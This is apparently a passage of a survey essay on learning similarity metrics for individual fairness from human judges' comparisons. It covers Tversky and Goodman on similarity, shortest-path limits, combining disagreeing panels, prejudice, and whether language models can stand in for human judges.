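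Each student rated a pair in only one direction, so this result does not show that individuals contradict themselves. Tversky and a colleague tested the same people in both directions. They flashed two letters at 32 people, who said whether the letters were identical. When the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials. When the roles were reversed, they did so in 12.4%.

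Tversky explains the asymmetry by treating each thing as a set of features. If $x$ has features $X$ and $y$ has features $Y$, the similarity of $x$ to $y$ is

$$S(x, y) = \theta f(X \cap Y) - \alpha f(X \setminus Y) - \beta f(Y \setminus X),$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The terms count the features the two share, those only $x$ has and those only $y$ has. People focus on whichever thing the question names first, so $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. Suppose a graduate with a thin file and a customer with a thick one share features worth 10, the graduate has others worth 1, and the customer has others worth 4. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the graduate's similarity to the customer is 8.0 and the customer's to the graduate is 6.5.

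Wording can remove much of this problem. Tversky expects symmetry when people judge how similar two things are "to each other", and asking whether a lender should treat two applicants alike also makes neither one the starting point. Triplet questions do have a starting point, but the asymmetry cancels if the value of a set of features is the sum of their separate values. When a judge decides whether A is more similar to B or to C, the extra attention to A lowers both similarities equally, so a symmetric measure can reproduce all the judge's answers.

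Tversky challenges the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He says such cases do not necessarily refute the inequality, because rankings cannot test it. Distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 violate the inequality, but adding 0.6 to each gives 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4, which satisfy it and have the same order. Triplet answers can therefore never reveal a violation. A lender can't fix a violation this way, because adding 0.6 to every distance would let it treat near-identical applicants very differently.

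### Whether naming the task is enough

The Jamaica example depends on "similar" changing meaning halfway through. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" for this kind of reason in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). Goodman argues that any two things share some property and no two share all of them. Counting shared properties does not help, because if every class of things counts as a property, any two of $n$ things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, so all pairs are equally similar.

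Counting only important properties does distinguish pairs, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice its shape and colour, but the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. He adds that once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous, since "the two discs are similar in being red" means only that both are red.

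Specifying a task answers the objection that similarity is an empty notion. Goodman accepts that the notion is clear within a given context, and a loan decision makes repayment relevant and excludes shared initials. The objection that the notion is superfluous also matters little, because if "similar for a loan" means "entitled to the same treatment by the lender", a researcher can drop the word "similar" and ask about treatment, as Shah did.

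However, a task doesn't determine how much each relevant feature counts. *Respects for similarity* (1993) argues that comparing two things partly determines the respects in which people compare them. A judge might focus on savings when both applicants are self-employed, and on steady income when only one is. Both choices are reasonable in lending, but a Mahalanobis distance cannot represent the switch because its feature weights are the same for every pair.

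Such switches can produce triangle violations within one task. Suppose the first and second applicants have the same repayment record, and the second and third have the same income. If the judge goes by the best match, she puts both pairs at distance zero. The triangle inequality then requires the first and third to be at distance zero too, although they differ in both income and record. Goodman gives the example of three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, every pair in a group may be alike without there being a reason for equal treatment that applies to the whole group.

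Philosophers have not generally accepted Goodman's dismissal of similarity. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) uses Tversky's theory and a later geometric theory to argue that his critique contains valuable insights but does not justify abandoning the concept. For fairness, his most useful point is that researchers who have fixed the task still have to check whether a judge's weights stay the same across pairs.

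### Chains and shortest paths

Four new applicants, again called A, B, C and D, earn $30,000, $33,000, $36,000 and $39,000 and are otherwise identical. A judge says the lender should treat A and B alike, B and C alike, and C and D alike, but she considers the other pairs different. Her tolerance for similar pairs is 0.05, and she would accept an approval probability 0.30 higher for D than for A.

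The lender cannot use that permission, because if each neighbouring pair stays within 0.05, D's probability can exceed A's by at most $0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15$. Her answers are logically consistent, since a distance proportional to income would produce the same pattern of similar and different pairs. But enforcing her strictest judgements keeps A's and D's probabilities closer together than she requires.

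The same thing happens with any set of judged pairs. If $c_{uv}$ is the largest permitted gap between two people in a judged pair, Shah shows that scores $p$ satisfy all the pair constraints exactly when

$$|p_u - p_v| \le \min\{1, \operatorname{dist}(u, v)\}$$

for every two people $u$ and $v$, where $\operatorname{dist}(u, v)$ is the length of the shortest path between them through judged pairs. The length of a path is the sum of its permitted gaps, and people with no path between them have no limit beyond 1. The gaps along a path add up, so no scores can exceed the limit. The limit is also attainable, as scores of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 show for the chain.

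Shortest-path distances always obey the triangle inequality, because a route through a third person is one of the possible paths. A classifier that satisfies every pair constraint exactly therefore obeys a metric, even if the judge's answers didn't form one and nobody tried to learn one. This applies to the framework of Jung and colleagues, who let judges' answers be arbitrary. If the constraints run in only one direction, the resulting distance may be asymmetric, so the limit on favouring A over D may differ from the limit on favouring D over A.

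Under exact enforcement, a single mistake can greatly restrict the scores. Suppose a lender has 20 strong applicants and 20 weak ones, and the judge considers two applicants alike only if they are in the same group. If she mistakenly marks one strong and one weak applicant as alike, a chain of at most three alike pairs links every strong applicant to every weak one. With a tolerance of 0.05 per pair, no strong applicant can then score more than 0.15 above any weak one, so one wrong answer among 780 pairs restricts all 400 pairs across the groups. Mistakenly marking two strong applicants as different only raises the limit between them from 0.05 to 0.10.

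Allowing some violations loosens these limits. In Jung and colleagues' framework, suppose gaps up to $\gamma = 0.05$ never count as violations and the average excess can be at most $\eta = 0.01$. If the judge has seen all twelve ordered pairs in the chain of four, the total excess can reach 0.12. The gap between A and D can then grow from 0.15 to 0.27, but the lender might instead use the whole allowance on B and C, whom the judge wanted treated alike.

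When a judge changes their mind, enforcing both the old and the new answers can also force the lender to change scores more than the new answers alone require. In an example from Shah, four people score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The judge first allows neighbours to differ by 1/3, then decides that the lowest two, and also the highest two, may differ by only 1/6. Satisfying just the new limits moves each score by 1/12, but it widens the middle gap to 1/2, which breaks the old limit. Satisfying both sets of limits means moving some scores by 1/6, twice as far. Shah proves that for $n$ people, enforcing the old limits as well can multiply the necessary movement by up to $n/2$, rounded down.

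### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is to repeat the question and take the majority answer. Asking three times raises the chance of getting a judge's usual answer from 86% to about 95%, but only from 60% to 65% for a less consistent judge. These figures assume that a judge's errors are independent, so repetition does not help with an anchor that affects her every time. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions at different times when the stakes are high, but consider a single session adequate when the answers are likely to be clear.

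Taking the majority of a judge's answers can also preserve a view she has given up. If she answers "alike" six times and then "different" four times, the majority is still "alike". Ilvento suggests replacing older judgements with newer ones as attitudes shift, which assumes the later answers are better. That assumption is reasonable if the judge changed her answer after reflection, but not if she changed it because she was tired at the end of a session.

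A noise model such as Bradley–Terry removes the need to repeat questions by assuming that errors become more common as the options get closer. The kidney studies support this pattern. They give less support to assuming the same level of noise for everyone, because on each divisive pair in the second study, some participants always gave the same answer while others split their answers evenly. The model also counts a reasoned change of mind as an error.

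#### Too close to call

Ilvento's relaxed model uses two fixed limits, $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_H$, to let the judge decline to make fine distinctions. When two distances differ by $\alpha_L$ or less, she says the comparison is too close to call. When they differ by at least $\alpha_H$, she answers correctly. In between, she may do either. Her numerical estimates of distance may also be wrong by up to $\alpha_H$.

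To use these answers, a researcher sorts people by distance from a representative, as in the exact method. Whenever the judge cannot separate a new person from someone already on the list, the researcher puts the two in the same group. The judge then gives a numerical distance for only one person in each group. With $\alpha_L = 0.05$ and distances between 0 and 1, there can be at most about 20 groups, so she gives at most about 20 numerical answers.

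The saving comes with large errors. Someone's distance from the representative may be off by $\alpha_H$ because of the numerical answer and by another $\alpha_H$ because of the grouping. The estimated distance between two people depends on two such values, so its error can reach $4\alpha_H$, or 0.32 if $\alpha_H = 0.08$. Subtracting 0.32 from the distances between the original four loan applicants would leave A and C 0.08 apart, B and C 0.03 apart, and every other pair at zero. For people the judge has never seen, the error bound is above 0.64.

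Answers of "too close to call" can also form chains. If three applicants are at distances of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18 from the representative, the judge may be able to tell the outer two apart but not the middle one from either neighbour. The middle applicant then joins whichever neighbour the researcher compares first. The model also assumes that the judge never errs on a clear comparison and never changes her mind. Even on the clearest kidney pairs, participants reversed themselves in 0.4% to 1% of answers. At that rate, a judge would make four to ten errors in a thousand clear triplets.

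#### Adjusting to the nearest metric

When a judge gives numerical distances that break the triangle inequality, a researcher can replace them with the closest set that obeys it. The result depends on how the researcher measures closeness. Suppose a judge places P and Q 0.10 apart, Q and R 0.10 apart, and P and R 0.50 apart. The last distance exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.30.

| Pair | Judge's answer | Only lowering distances | Smallest sum of squared changes |
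|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Q and R | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P and R | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Minimising squared changes treats errors in all three answers, and in both directions, as equally plausible. It also doubles the gap the lender may leave between P and Q, whom the judge considered very similar. Minimising the sum of absolute changes has no unique solution, because lowering the longest distance by 0.30 gives the same total as raising either short one by 0.30.

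An adjustment that only lowers distances preserves every protection the judge gave. It produces the shortest-path distance, so it is equivalent to enforcing each answer exactly. But it treats small distances as correct, so one that is too small by mistake will lower others too. The choice between these adjustments therefore depends on whether the lender would rather risk permitting unfair treatment or forbidding legitimate differences in treatment.

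#### Returning contradictions to the judge

A researcher can instead show the judge her conflicting answers and ask which she wants to keep. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who prefer to weigh many features, and collecting their reasons as well as their choices. This assumes that reflection makes judgements better and not just more consistent. A judge might change a considered answer just to look consistent, or defend her first answer because she gave it first. Asking whether she is sure is probably not enough, since the kidney participants rarely went back. She needs to see both answers together and, if the conflict involves a chain of judgements, what the chain implies for the people at its ends.

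### Error around a metric, or no metric

These remedies either recover the judge's standard or replace it with another, depending on whether she had a metric to begin with. The argument that contradictions are only errors has three premises:

1. The judge has a settled view of how far apart any two people are for the task.
2. The distances in that view obey the rules for a metric.
3. Her answers depart from the view only through errors that average out or stay within a known limit.

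If all three are true, enough well-chosen answers will reveal the metric, at least approximately. The kidney studies offer some support for a settled view, since people almost always repeated their answers in clear cases. They also fit the idea that errors concentrate on close calls, although the drift between sessions suggests that not every departure averages out. But reversal rates provide no evidence that a settled view obeys the rules for a metric, because a person could give the same Jamaica, Cuba and Russia judgements every time.

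Tversky's results count against that premise. Random error would tend to cancel across 154 people and 21 pairs of countries, but the asymmetry remained. Supporters of a metric can reply that his questions produced the asymmetry by naming one country first, and that he did not measure a violation of the triangle inequality.

The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. People work out which features matter, and how much, while they compare a particular pair.
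2. There is therefore no distance between two people until someone asks about them.
3. A fitted metric summarises the answers to one set of questions and does not describe a standard the judge already held.

*Respects for similarity* and the interviews with kidney participants support the claim that people partly work out what matters as they go. A distance may still exist beforehand, because a judge who reasons afresh about each pair may be consistent, just as someone who adds up a column of figures afresh each time can get the same total. The argument against a prior distance is stronger where the judge's answer depends on which pair she saw last or which features the comparison brought to mind.

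An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers could ask a judge, in neutral wording, how large a gap in treatment is acceptable between each pair in a group of three people, then repeat the questions in random order over several weeks. If averaging her answers shrinks the violations of the triangle inequality, they were mostly error. If the violations persist, the gaps she accepts do not form a metric, however many answers are collected.

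A lender that enforces all the judge's limits exactly will still impose the shortest-path metric. If she never held that metric, the lender has to justify the extra restrictions as its own choice rather than as a better estimate of her opinion. It could argue, for instance, that it should keep every protection she asked for, even if that means treating some pairs more alike than she required.

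## Whose comparisons define the metric

A metric learned from comparisons reflects the views of the people who made them. Loan officers might place a borrower who took a long career break far from one who worked throughout, while people who have taken such breaks might place the two close together. The choice of panel therefore affects which borrowers get protection.

Ilvento assumes that there is a judge who is fair-minded, free of explicit bias and arbitrary preferences, honest, and knowledgeable about who is similar to whom for the task. She admits that this gives little guidance on finding such a person, and considers the selection a philosophical, political and social question. She asks, for instance, whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the judges, and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias. Such a test would require someone to decide which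 answers count as biased before the judges had answered anything.

### The candidates

Domain experts can interpret facts that a file doesn't explain. An experienced loan officer may know that income from seasonal farm work is steadier than it looks on paper. But experts usually learn their trade in the institutions whose decisions are in question. An officer who has refused applicants from certain postcodes for twenty years may regard those refusals as sound judgement. AI experts have a different limitation. According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), they rely on group statistics, which are practical to compute, whereas the people affected put more weight on fairness between individuals or want both group and individual fairness.

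Jung and colleagues cite philosophers who hold that the people affected by a decision, along with experts who understand the context, are the best judges of its fairness. They also cite work on the power imbalances that arise when only designers and researchers have a say. People don't seem to need technical training to make these judgements. In the study *I think this is fair* (2025), laypeople chose which features to protect, matched different fairness measures to different features, and set mostly strict limits on unfairness. Some changed their priorities as they worked, so a short session may record only a first impression.

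The main objection to asking affected people is self-interest. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research on "outcome favorability bias", which found that demographic groups perceive a biased model differently when its predictions favour them. Even if researchers don't ask applicants about their own files, an applicant with a short credit history still gains if the metric treats short and long histories as similar. Affected people can also have opposing interests. For example, a bail decision affects both the defendant and anyone the defendant might harm.

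A random sample of the public prevents the lender, or any other interested party, from picking the judges. It also fits Dwork and colleagues' suggestion that the metric should be society's best current approximation. However, most people know little about lending, and a representative sample has the same prejudices as the population. The sample may also leave out small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of its members.

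If some seats are reserved for members of historically disadvantaged groups, those judges may know why a person's file contains little information, when other judges see only that it does. Ilvento expects that some judges will be chosen because they have a distinctive viewpoint or experience with a particular group. But members of a group disagree, so one or two of them cannot speak for the rest. Reserved seats also achieve little if the other judges can always outvote the people who hold them.

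The published studies mostly asked whoever was easy to recruit.

| Study | Judges | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 43 undergraduates | Pairs of defendants |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 online participants with jury experience | Defendants' risk of reoffending |
| Shah | Ten annotators, then 30 Black and 30 white online respondents | Pairs of defendants, then score gaps |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 234 online participants in the US with bachelor's degrees | Different predictions for similar defendants |
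| Lahoti and colleagues | Current and past residents | Safety of their neighbourhoods |
| Dorner and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Pairs of online comments |

None of the four studies of defendants set out to recruit people who had been defendants, victims or court staff. Jung and colleagues say such people are hard to reach and suggest asking prison inmates in future. The residents are the closest to affected people, but they rated safety rather than fairness. These panels are good enough to test a method, but a court could not defend a metric by citing undergraduates' approval.

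### Combining judges who disagree

Suppose two judges, Nadia and Owen, compare three loan applicants, P, Q and R. Both consider P strong and R weak. Q has a good repayment record but recently returned to work after a long break. Nadia thinks Q is nearly as strong as P, while Owen thinks Q is barely stronger than R.

| Pair | Nadia | Owen | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
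| Q and R | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| P and R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking the smaller distance for each pair satisfies both judges, because the lender never exceeds either one's limit. But the result need not be a metric, as Shah also notes. Here P and R are 0.5 apart, although the route through Q is only 0.2. A lender that respected the two short distances could not let the approval probabilities of P and R differ by more than 0.2. The judges' disagreement about Q therefore more than halves the permitted gap between P and R, even though they agree on the distance between those two. The minimum also gives every judge a veto, so a single judge who put everyone at distance zero would force the lender to treat all applicants identically.

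Taking the larger distance always gives a metric if each judge's distances do. Let $k$ be the judge with the largest distance between $x$ and $z$. Then

$$d_{\max}(x,z) = d_k(x,z) \le d_k(x,y) + d_k(y,z) \le d_{\max}(x,y) + d_{\max}(y,z).$$

But the maximum breaks the stricter judge's limit. Nadia would allow a gap of at most 0.1 between P and Q, and the maximum allows 0.5. Ilvento also takes the largest of several estimates when she measures distances from several representatives. That is safe for a single judge, because none of the estimates exceeds that judge's true distance. But judges may hold different true distances, so an estimate from one can exceed the true distance of another.

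The average is also a metric, but it lets the lender exceed Nadia's limit for P and Q by 0.2, and Owen's limit for Q and R by the same amount. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Owen expected Nadia to answer 0.1 for P and Q, he could report 0.9 and bring the average up to his real view of 0.5.

When judges answer questions about treatment instead of giving distances, the usual way to combine their answers is by voting. A minority can then lose on every pair that matters to it. Suppose two of ten judges come from a neighbourhood that lenders used to avoid. They say that twelve applicants from there should each do at least as well as a particular applicant from elsewhere. The other eight judges see no need for these twelve constraints, so a majority vote rejects them all.

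Weighting each constraint by its share of support, as Jung and colleagues do, can have the same result. Suppose the panel considers 90 ordered pairs and the lender exceeds each of the twelve constraints by 0.25. The average weighted excess is $12 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 / 90$, or about 0.007. If the lender is allowed an average excess of up to 0.01, it can ignore all twelve. Had all ten judges endorsed the constraints, the average would have been 0.033 and the lender would have had to change its decisions. A rule that guaranteed the minority some of its constraints would have to use the whole set of answers rather than one pair at a time.

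Ilvento suggests taking the minimum only for small disagreements, such as when two judges put people in the same order but give slightly different distances. She would first put the distances on a common scale where necessary, then take the smaller ones. Rescaling assumes that the judges use numbers differently. If one judge's distances are all five times another's because the first judge tolerates more unequal treatment, rescaling would erase a real disagreement.

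When people strongly disagree, Ilvento would have them discuss it, with outside parties if necessary, because the next step depends on why they disagree. Owen may know less than Nadia about career breaks, in which case Nadia can explain. The file may have shown Q's income incorrectly, in which case someone should correct it. Or society may have no settled view on whether a break should count against a borrower, in which case Ilvento thinks a fair procedure may be better than a standard for outcomes. Averaging 0.1 and 0.5 would give 0.3 in all three cases and hide the reason for the disagreement.

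Ilvento would worry about a system whose judges never disagreed. She hopes, but has not shown, that people will settle a dispute about two particular applicants more easily than one about hypothetical cases or group statistics, even if only by agreeing on another procedure. A confident judge may persuade the others without being right. Recording each judge's answers before the discussion would at least show whose answers changed.

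### Separate standards for separate communities

Shah used surveys to elicit a similarity standard for each community. Ten annotators labelled 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants as similar or not similar. Shah measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.549 for the African-American pairs and 0.512 for the white pairs. If the annotators called half the pairs similar, two of them would have agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs.

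Shah fitted a metric to each population's majority answers and counted a tie as "not similar", so a pair that split a panel five to five received no protection. Counting ties as "similar" would have been just as easy and would have favoured equal treatment.

In the second survey, thirty Black respondents judged score gaps between similar African-American defendants, and thirty white respondents judged gaps between similar white defendants. Shah estimated the gap each respondent would accept half the time. The median gap was 0.039 for Black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents.

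These medians suggest that the Black respondents were stricter, but the survey does not establish this. Shah reports an interval for a different measure, the largest cut-off below which a respondent accepted at least 90% of the gaps. The medians on this measure were 0.035 and 0.060, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.035 to 0.075, so the data are consistent with a difference in either direction or none. A test on the half-acceptance points gave a borderline p-value of 0.05. Even a clear difference could be due to the respondents or to the pairs they saw, because each panel judged only defendants of its own race.

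Respondents within each panel also disagreed. On the 90% measure, the middle half of the Black respondents ranged from 0.020 to 0.100, and the middle half of the white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178. Both ranges are much wider than the difference between the medians, so a single "community tolerance" would misrepresent many members of either community.

Applying several communities' standards to the same people can require much larger score changes than applying any one of them. In the earlier example, Shah's four people score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose one community, Northside, wants the lowest two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and the highest two as well. Another, Southside, wants this only for the middle two.

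| Standard enforced | New scores | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Northside only | 1/12, 1/4, 3/4, 11/12 | 1/12 |
| Southside only | 0, 5/12, 7/12, 1 | 1/12 |
| Both | 1/4, 5/12, 7/12, 3/4 | 1/4 |

The communities don't contradict each other about any pair, but satisfying both requires moving scores three times as far as satisfying just one. Northside's standard alone can be met by moving the middle two people's scores apart, and Southside's by moving them closer together. When both standards apply, the three limits form a chain, so the highest score can exceed the lowest by at most 1/2. The original gap was 1, so the score at one end has to move by at least 1/4.

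Shah introduces the example for a designer who doesn't yet know which standard will apply, but the calculation is the same when both apply at once. For $n$ people, satisfying all the standards together can take up to $n-1$ times as much movement as satisfying the most demanding one alone, though the movement never exceeds 1/2. If every gap the communities permit is at least 0.05, the multiple cannot exceed 19, however many people there are.

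Comparisons made only within communities allow a much worse outcome. Shah points out that a system could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. A court could then rate every African-American defendant as high-risk and every white defendant as low-risk without breaking either panel's standard, because scores would not differ within either community. Preventing this requires comparisons across communities, and someone must decide whose judges make them. Shah describes this decision as a further moral choice that the surveys do not settle.

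### Prejudice and prior moral judgements

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) raises objections that apply to any panel. He calls the use of human judges promising, since moral philosophers also rely on people's reactions to particular cases. But aggregating many judgements removes only errors that point in different directions. Suppose two applicants of different races should be 0.10 apart, but judges place such pairs 0.10 too far apart on average. With a thousand judges, the average will be very close to 0.20, and the lender may treat the two applicants twice as differently as it should.

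The judges may be unaware of their prejudice. Fleisher cites a large body of psychological research on implicit bias, and notes that researchers dispute how much of this bias is explicit bias that people conceal. The distinction makes little difference for a metric, because concealed bias distorts the answers in the same way. He adds that replacing the metric with complaints from auditors doesn't avoid the problem, since auditors can be biased too.

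Taking the minimum of the judges' distances corrects some prejudice but preserves the rest. If Owen ranks Q low because of Q's race, the merged metric uses Nadia's short distance between P and Q, which protects Q. But it also uses Owen's short distance between Q and R, so the lender can't approve Q at a rate more than 0.1 above R's, even though R is a much weaker applicant.

Fleisher's second objection is that individual fairness presupposes the moral judgement it appears to supply. He compares two university admissions systems that both take race into account. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and it predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Someone could write a metric for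 each system under which it treats similar people similarly. A person must already think the second system's use of race is fairer to prefer it. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment can't be the definition of fairness.

Supporters of learned metrics can accept this conclusion. Fleisher himself considers the reply that judges supply the moral judgements and the metric combines them, so that a lender can check millions of pairs nobody has discussed. He finds it promising, as long as the judgements are consistent with one another. On this view, the metric records what a panel thinks is fair. It can be useful without defining fairness, but its authority depends on the panel. Ilvento's condition that judges be fair-minded does not remove the circularity, because whoever selects them needs some idea of fairness first.

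Fleisher also doubts that a metric can always represent the judgements. He imagines an admissions committee that can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher, and the committee still can't choose. Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire, and C+ Claire with the higher score. Fleisher takes indecision to mean equal distance from the ideal, which gives $d(A,B) = d(A,C)$ and $d(A,B) = d(A,C+)$. But Claire has clearly improved, so $d(A,C+) < d(A,C)$, which contradicts the two equalities.

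A judge who could answer "too close to call" would avoid this contradiction. Distances of 0.300 for Bridget, 0.305 for Claire and 0.295 for Claire with the higher score are consistent if the judge can't detect differences below 0.01. But Fleisher argues that the committee may have no common scale for community service and scientific achievement, even an imprecise one, in which case the three numbers would represent nothing. He considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, which could leave some applicants unranked, but such a ranking could constrain decisions only weakly. Jung and colleagues make a similar concession for single pairs by allowing the answer "no constraint".

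### Ways to limit prejudice

The simplest precautions are to hide race from the judges or, as Ilvento suggests, to check whether other judges answer differently when race is removed or changed.

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind about defendants from Maryland. They selected 14 pairs of defendants with very similar criminal histories in which a model had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. Each participant saw all the pairs and said whether the different predictions were fair. One group saw only criminal histories, and the other groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

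| Information shown | Different predictions rated fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| With race | 55.9% |
| With sex | 54.2% |
| With age | 58.5% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that a similarity metric ignore race but use age and sex. The ratings alone can't support this distinction, since showing race made no more detectable difference than showing sex. In arguing against using race, they also draw on 13 written comments that mentioned it. Eleven of these came from participants who called the predictions unfair and said that race had not affected their view. Their argument for using age is based partly on US law, where courts scrutinise distinctions by age less strictly than those by race or sex.

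The experiment is also weak evidence that the participants were unprejudiced. They received bonuses for fairness ratings that matched "common sense", which gave them a reason to choose the socially expected answer. An overall rate could hide opposite reactions to pairs in which the Black defendant got the high-risk label and pairs in which the white defendant did. In the group that saw no demographic information, 54% of ratings accepted opposite predictions for pairs that the researchers had selected as highly similar. The participants either saw important differences between the defendants or did not think that similar defendants must get similar predictions.

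Ranking each group separately, as Lahoti and colleagues do, also limits the effect of a judge's prejudice. If a judge underrated all Black applicants by the same amount, their ranking within the group would not change, but a judge who underrated Black women in particular would still rank them too low among Black applicants.

Ilvento proposes making judges replaceable by learning a separate metric for each one and merging the metrics afterwards. The lender can then add or remove a judge, or change the merging rule, without starting again. Someone could also recompute the merged metric without Owen to see which applicants the change would affect. But the judges can no longer divide the questions among themselves. Ten judges sharing the work of sorting 1,000 people around one representative would answer about 9,000 triplets in total, while ten separate metrics would require up to 89,770. Replacing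 judges also doesn't remove a prejudice that their successors share.

People outside the panel might notice such a prejudice if they could examine specific cases. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that definitions of individual fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any unfairness should produce finite evidence. A pair of applicants can provide such evidence. If the lender publishes its metric, a rejected applicant can point to a similar person who was approved, and a critic can point to two people whom the metric wrongly places far apart. Real loan files are private, so public debate might have to use invented profiles, which can omit whatever made a real case difficult.

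Fleisher recommends using individual fairness alongside group statistics. If a panel places Black applicants slightly too far from comparable white applicants, each pair may look reasonable, but the approval rates of the two groups may reveal the pattern. Jung and colleagues' algorithm can enforce judges' constraints and statistical ones together. Using group statistics also requires moral choices about which groups to compare and which differences between them are acceptable.

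Some recent work lets affected people choose the fairness standard itself instead of judging pairs. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* reviews studies in which people correct individual predictions, pick the model whose results they prefer, or select a fairness measure after seeing it explained. It objects that these approaches all confine people to existing measures, although recent studies found that people want to define their own. In *I think this is fair*, some participants wanted a system to meet two measures at once, or wanted to combine parts of different measures into a new one. Pair questions give people more freedom, since judges can express a view that matches no existing measure. But judges do not see the general rule that their answers produce, so they can't easily object to it.

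### Language models in place of human judges

Language models could answer thousands of comparisons cheaply, and some researchers already use them to assess fairness. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias in language models, compared several models' ratings of responses with human ratings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, and the paper recommends using models as judges to reduce expensive human annotation. But a rank correlation shows only that models and people put responses in roughly the same order. It would not change if a model scored every response two points lower than people did. A fairness metric also needs a unit, which determines how large a gap in treatment is acceptable.

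Models do much worse at predicting individual people's views of fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that 150 people had answered about dividing treasure among four pirates. The seven models' answers agreed with the corresponding person's between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, agreed 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4-14B. The models tended to apply stricter standards than people did. Unlike the participants, they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense.

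Participants judged their own share of some goods rather than comparing two applicants, so the percentages may not carry over to similarity questions. The pattern of agreement is more informative. Models matched people best on very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with one another. If the same holds for loan applicants, a model will be least reliable on the pairs that divide a panel, such as P and Q.

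Training two models on the participants' judgements did not solve the problem. Han and colleagues found that the models moved towards the most common answer instead of reproducing the range of views. They suspect that existing datasets are too small. A lender using such a model would in effect decide every pair by majority vote, and the two judges from the avoided neighbourhood would again be outvoted.

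*LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests models on real criminal cases, notes that they may also give different responses to identical input, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The paper therefore measures inconsistency separately from bias.

*Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) uses no human judges. It measures similarity with text embeddings, which represent a text's content as numbers, and instructs a language model to give similar medical exam questions similar scores. This may suit exam questions, which have a correct answer, but it may not suit loan applications. Two applications can read almost identically except for a missed payment that matters, or read very differently only because one applicant writes in a second language.

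Even a model that predicted a panel's answers perfectly would not replace the panel. One reason to ask affected people or a public sample is that they are entitled to a say in the standard, and predicting their answers does not give them one. A lender could still use a model to find pairs on which people are likely to disagree and send those to the judges, though Han and colleagues' results suggest first checking that the model can identify such pairs.
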